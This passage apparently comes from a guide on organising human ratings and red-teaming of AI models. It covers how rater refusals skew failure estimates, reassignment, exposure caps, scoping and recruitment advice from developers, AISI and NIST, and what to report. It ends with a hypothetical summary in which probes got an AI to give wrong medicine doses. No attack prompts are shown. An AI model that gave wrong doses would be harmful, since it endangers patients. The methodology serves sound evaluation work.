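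Refusals leave gaps in the data even when the organiser assigns outputs at random. Suppose raters receive 1,000 outputs, 50 of them about self-harm, and decline 30 of those 50. They find 4 failures among the 20 self-harm outputs they rate and 38 among the other 950. The overall failure rate must lie between 4.2% and 7.2%, depending on how many of the 30 declined outputs are failures, but the rate for self-harm could be between 8% and 68%. The refusals add little uncertainty to the overall rate but leave the organiser knowing very little about self-harm, which may be the subject that matters most.

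When a rater declines an output, the best remedy is to pass it to someone who has agreed in advance to see that kind of material. Replacing it with an easier output would keep the number of ratings up but hide the fact that the declined output went unrated. The organiser should pick the new rater at random from those willing and record both the refusal and the reassignment. When conference organisers reassigned papers by hand, Saveski and colleagues had to treat the original reviews as missing and ignore the new ones, because the reassignments followed no known rule.

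People who are willing to read about self-harm may judge it more leniently or more strictly than those who decline would. Having the willing raters also rate some of the outputs that the others accepted would reveal such a difference. Raters should be able to decline after reading a short warning, without opening the output or explaining themselves, though an optional reason helps the organiser distinguish distress from lack of knowledge.

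Routing outputs by skill can make the burden worse, because the person who is best at judging or provoking disturbing material will receive the most of it. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which red-teamers felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. A weekly cap on how much of this material each person sees is therefore worth some loss of accuracy. If every willing rater has reached the cap, the organiser should leave the output unrated and report the gap.

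### Guidance on scope, recruitment and reporting

Ahmad and colleagues advise developers to start by asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". At OpenAI, internal teams usually set the first priorities because they know what the model can probably do, and outside testers then widen or refine them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives similar advice in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025). It recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and explain why the evidence is sufficient. The organiser can then check coverage against the stated requirements.

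*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and three public events, raises the question of who gets to define a problem. In Singapore, outside experts helped define the problem in workshops before the red-teaming challenge.

Whom to recruit depends on the scope of the testing. OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences and cybersecurity when it tested GPT-4, but to misinformation and bias in pictures when it tested DALL-E 3. Ahmad and colleagues expect that testers will need more knowledge to judge the outputs of more capable models. They also note that early access gives an advantage to testers with research or business interests, which is a reason to record testers' affiliations as well as their expertise. Testing an early model without safeguards can show what the system is capable of, but the failure rate may not apply to the product that users get.

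Ahmad and colleagues suggest publishing details such as the versions tested, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples that influenced decisions. To judge coverage, a reader also needs the number of attempts in each area, including unsuccessful ones, and the areas that people declined. NIST's questionnaire for red-teamers covered some of this. It asked how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort these took and whether any harmful results fell outside the scenario.

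AISI's example in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses red-team results to estimate how much effort it would take to misuse a system. The estimate can be informative even when the red team chose its own methods, because real attackers also choose theirs. But it depends on the red team being at least as skilled and persistent as the attackers.

NIST's recent guidance is more developed for automated tests than for human raters. Its early 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks, and NIST says it expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, in the draft, NIST tells evaluators to report margins of error and not to generalise beyond a test's intended scope. ExecutiveGov also reports that a companion publication, AI 800-3, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population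 of similar questions. Human ratings need the same distinction, but it is more complicated there because raters may have chosen the questions.

NIST has since released a draft framework for organisations that want to build evaluations around their own objectives, which ANSI describes in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In December 2026, NIST was also inviting comments on draft practices for measuring uplift, or how much AI adds to what people can do.

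An organiser who used the second split in the budget table could report the results as briefly as in this hypothetical example. Auditors drew 200 answers at random from November's traffic, rated 194 of them and found 39 failures, or 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. They declined to rate the other six, so the failure rate for the whole sample would be between 19.5% and 22.5%, depending on how many of those six were failures. Experts made 160 probes, 20 in each of eight assigned areas, and found three ways to get the AI to give a wrong medicine dose. All the probes were in English, and nobody tested uploaded files.
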